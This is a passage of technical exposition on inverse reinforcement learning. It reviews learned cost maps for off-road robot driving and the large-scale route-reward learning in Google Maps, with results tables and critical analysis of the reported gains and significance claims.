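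Two laser scanners measured the surroundings. The researchers divided a 25-metre square of ground into 10,000 cells and gave the network three numbers for each: the mean height of the laser points in the cell, the variance of their heights, and whether the cell was visible in any scan. These 30,000 inputs are much closer to raw data than a distance to the nearest obstacle, although a person still had to choose height as a feature. The network produced a cost for every cell.

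The baseline was a hand-made cost map that the team already used on its vehicles. It treats cells with a large height variance as obstacles and widens each obstacle by the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the vehicle.

One test measured how well each map predicted held-out drives. A second test measured how well each map distinguished drivable trajectories from artificial ones that ran into obstacles. For this, the researchers set each network's cost threshold strictly enough to reject every collision, then counted how many drivable trajectories it also rejected. Lower values are better in every column of the table.

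| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood of human drives | Distance from human route | Drivable trajectories rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Network with pooling | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |

All three networks predicted human driving better than the hand-made map, as expected, because training maximises the likelihood of human drives. Only the multi-scale network also recognised drivable ground better than the hand-made map. It has one branch with pooling and one without. Pooling merges neighbouring cells, which helps where laser points are sparse but blurs the position of obstacles. With the same demonstrations, whether the learned map was usable at a safe threshold depended on the architecture.

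The rejection rates of 47.1%, 20.6% and 44.1% match 16, 7 and 15 out of 34, so this test may have used only a few dozen drivable trajectories. The researchers chose the test trajectories at random from a set in which many overlap, so much of the test ground probably also appeared in training. Nobody had fitted the hand-made map to the demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that a learned cost can beat an engineer's cost on familiar paths, but not how well IRL would have done with the engineer's features.

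### A tilted scanner

Wulfmeier and colleagues then introduced a 1° error in the assumed tilt of one scanner. This shifts a laser point 12 metres away up or down by about 21 cm. The two scanners then give different heights for flat ground, which raises the variance in the cell and fills the hand-made map with false obstacles. The hand-made map rejected 97.1% of the drivable trajectories, while the multi-scale network rejected 52.5%.

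They attribute the network's advantage to its training data, in which people had often driven over ground that looked like this. That suggests the training recordings had the same fault. If so, demonstrations can correct a systematic input error without anyone diagnosing it, but the result doesn't show that a network trained on good data would cope if a scanner slipped later.

### Ground that nobody drives over

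In maximum-entropy training, a cell that neither the expert nor the model visits produces no error, so its predicted cost depends on how the network generalises from similar-looking cells. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, addressed this by first training the network to reproduce the hand-made map, which supplies a target for every cell and requires no human labelling. They then continued training on the demonstrations.

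On a version of the data with shorter trajectories, the negative log-likelihood was 56.40 for the hand-made map, 47.54 for a network trained only on demonstrations and 46.77 for a network with pretraining. The distance from human routes fell more clearly, from 0.286 for the hand-made map to 0.218 without pretraining and 0.182 with it. Pretraining also raised the network's precision, which is the share of trajectories classified as drivable that were in fact drivable.

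The final network could improve on the hand-made rule it started from. The rule marks slopes and underpasses as obstacles because the laser points in a cell cover a large range of heights, but it can miss stairs because each step is low. In the example maps, the pretrained network treated slopes as drivable and stairs as obstacles. These maps were selected, so they don't show how often the network got such places right.

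All the learned maps also showed obstacles starting about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrations. During training, the planner's paths sometimes extended beyond the recorded ones, so the updates made distant ground more costly. The network can presumably recognise distant ground by its sparser laser points. Wulfmeier and colleagues present this as a way to limit how far the vehicle relies on its sensors. It is also a case of reward misidentification, because the cost reflects where the researchers cut the recordings rather than what the drivers wanted to avoid. Thousands more recordings of the same length would reinforce this error.

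The maps cover only fixed obstacles. The planner uses the sensor readings from the start of a trajectory. In *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation*, Wulfmeier calls this a weakness in places where things move.

### Learning routes from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) used over 4,000 times as many demonstrations to learn to recommend a route between any two places. Each state is a point in the road network. Each action takes the next road segment, and its outcome is certain. The worldwide network has about 200 million states.

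The reward uses features of each road segment rather than raw input. These features include predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. The map defines the dynamics, so the method needs no environment samples.

The researchers used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, with the two sets taken from different dates within the same two weeks. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 road segments. The travellers were navigating with Google Maps, so the app's recommendations probably influenced some of the demonstrations.

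To make training feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Accuracy was nearly the same in large and small regions. Accuracy fell when they applied one region's reward in another. The rewards evidently reflected regional differences, which could be in people's route preferences or in how the map records roads.

### A planner that is random at first

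Full maximum-entropy IRL sums over every possible route, including routes with loops, so the partition function can be infinite. Suppose every junction offers three roads, each with a reward of −1. With each extra step, the number of routes triples, but the weight of each route, exp(R(τ)), falls only by a factor of about 2.7. Long routes then dominate the sum, and it diverges. With a reward of −1.2 per road, the weight falls by a factor of about 3.3 and the sum is finite. Barnes and colleagues saw the training loss jump when rewards came too close to zero, and proved that a threshold of this kind is the cause.

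Their own algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), limits the random part of the planning to H steps.

1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search for the best path, finds the highest total reward from each point to the destination. This is the starting value v(s).
2. The algorithm applies the soft-maximum update from the grid method H times, so that v(s) counts all the alternatives within the horizon and not only the best one.
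3. The model's traveller chooses roads at random according to these values for H steps, then follows the best route to the destination.
4. Training corrects the reward from the difference between real and predicted use of each segment, much as in the grid method.

Suppose that turning left leads to a fork with two routes to the destination, turning right leads to only one, and each of the three routes has a total reward of −2. If the planner uses only the best route in each direction, left and right are equally likely. If it counts every route, as maximum-entropy IRL does, left has a probability of two-thirds. RHIP gives left a probability of two-thirds if the fork is within the horizon and one-half if it is beyond it.

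RHIP was most accurate with H = 10, and at that setting it trained 70% faster than full maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people, too, weigh up nearby alternatives and plan roughly beyond them. Faster training is the new planner's main benefit, as the improvement in accuracy was tiny. With the best form of reward, RHIP matched 50.30% of car trips exactly and maximum-entropy IRL 50.07% (p = 0.051). For two-wheelers, RHIP led the next-best method by 0.18 percentage points (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant, but the threshold they use, 0.122, is the larger of the two p-values. Neither difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the test is probably conservative because all the methods faced the same trips.

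### Separating the gains

The form of the reward mattered much more than the planner. Barnes and colleagues compared four forms in nine metropolitan areas. Each started from an existing hand-tuned cost, which is the predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The linear reward is a weighted sum of features. The network has two hidden layers of 18 units and uses the same kind of features. The sparse reward adds a separate adjustable number for every road segment. Worldwide, the linear reward has about 3,900 parameters, the network about 144,000 and the sparse reward about 360 million.

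The table gives results for RHIP. A route counts as accurate only if it matches the traveller's route exactly. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Reward | Car accuracy | Car overlap | Car negative log-likelihood | Two-wheeler accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned cost | 42.74% | 68.23% | – | 44.75% |
| Linear | 45.52% | 69.65% | 3.93 | 49.43% |
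| Network | 46.26% | 69.55% | 3.59 | 50.00% |
| Sparse | 49.26% | 70.95% | 26.75 | 54.08% |
| Network and sparse | 50.30% | 70.86% | 2.88 | 55.64% |

Replacing the linear reward with the network raised car accuracy by 0.74 percentage points. With 360,000 test trips, that is about six standard errors, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the sparse terms raised accuracy far more, by 3.74 points with the linear reward and 4.04 points with the network.

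The network's benefit also depended on the algorithm. With an older method that compares each trip with a single best route, the network was no better than the linear reward (42.41% against 42.44%), and adding it to the sparse terms lowered accuracy from 48.53% to 46.82%. The network had 18 units per layer, and a wider one might have done better, but these results suggest that the linear reward's main weakness was missing information about particular roads, which no function of the existing features could supply.

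### One number for every road segment

Two of the largest sparse terms corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old cost sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The sparse term for that segment became strongly positive and cancelled the mistaken penalty. In Spokane, the map wrongly marked a stretch with flexible posts as drivable, and its sparse term became strongly negative.

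A single error like this can make the predicted route wrong for every trip that should use the road. An exact match requires about 100 correct segments, so correcting one can turn a failure into a success while hardly changing the overlap. This would explain why the sparse terms raised accuracy by several points but overlap by only about one.

There is plenty of data to fit so many terms. If all 110 million training trips were of average length for a car, they would contain about 11 billion segment crossings, or roughly 30 per parameter. Most of these crossings are on main roads, which leaves few for side streets, so a penalty on the absolute size of each term keeps it near zero unless the trip data support a different value.

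The sparse reward's poor likelihood needs another explanation. Barnes and colleagues do not give one, but the scale of the rewards is a likely cause. If the figure of 26.75 is an average per trip, the typical trip had a probability of about two in a trillion under this reward, compared with about 6% when the reward also included the network. If the best route has a reward of −30 and the route a traveller took has −36, the second is about 400 times less likely than the first. Dividing both rewards by 3 leaves the ranking unchanged, but the second route is now only about 7 times less likely. A linear reward can shrink all its costs together by reducing a few weights, and a network can do something similar. A sparse reward would have to adjust hundreds of millions of terms separately, with a penalty for changing each one. It could therefore rank routes well and still give far too little probability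 to routes other than the best one. Adding the network would correct the scale, which fits the fall from 26.75 to 2.88.

Rewards for individual segments can also include shaping, but it does little harm here because each segment has a fixed start and end. Shaping therefore leaves the best route unchanged, even for a new destination or after a road closes. This makes routing an unusually favourable case for reusing a reward with new starts and goals.

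The Google Maps study is a less favourable case for unseen roads. The sparse terms learned in Nottingham don't apply to another city, so, as Barnes and colleagues acknowledge, the model can't be trained in a small area and then used worldwide. For a newly built road, the network or the linear reward would have to estimate the reward from the road's features alone. The reward table that Gleave and Habryka fitted to a single grid had the same limit.

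Changes to familiar roads are also a risk. If the owner of the Nottingham gate started closing it at night, the learned term would keep routing drivers through it until the model was retrained. The experiment could hardly detect such problems, because the training and test trips came from the same fortnight and covered mostly the same roads.

### The worldwide result

Barnes and colleagues trained only the combined reward, with network and sparse terms, on the whole world. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. The learned reward matched 49.58% of car trips, compared with 42.83% for the hand-tuned cost. This is a gain of 6.75 percentage points, which they report as a relative gain of 15.9%.

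They did not train the simpler rewards worldwide, so the share of that gain due to deep learning is unknown. In the nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain over the hand-tuned cost was 6.5% for the linear reward, 8.2% for the network, 15.3% for the sparse terms and 17.7% for the combination. The sparse terms, which use no neural network, therefore achieved most of the improvement there.

In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) also describes a 24.1% gain for two-wheelers as global, but states that two-wheeler data were not available worldwide. The two-wheeler results come from the smaller experimental region. Barnes mentions benefits for users in live experiments but gives no figures.

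The deployed system calculates and stores the reward of every road segment in advance. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary path search uses the stored values to find the best route, so the network doesn't have to run while the user waits. A learned policy would have to run at every junction of every requested route.

Neither the driving study nor the Google Maps study reports how performance changed with fewer demonstrations. They show that learned rewards can be useful with 25,000 trajectories or 110 million trips, but not whether a network needed more demonstrations than a weighted sum of features would have.
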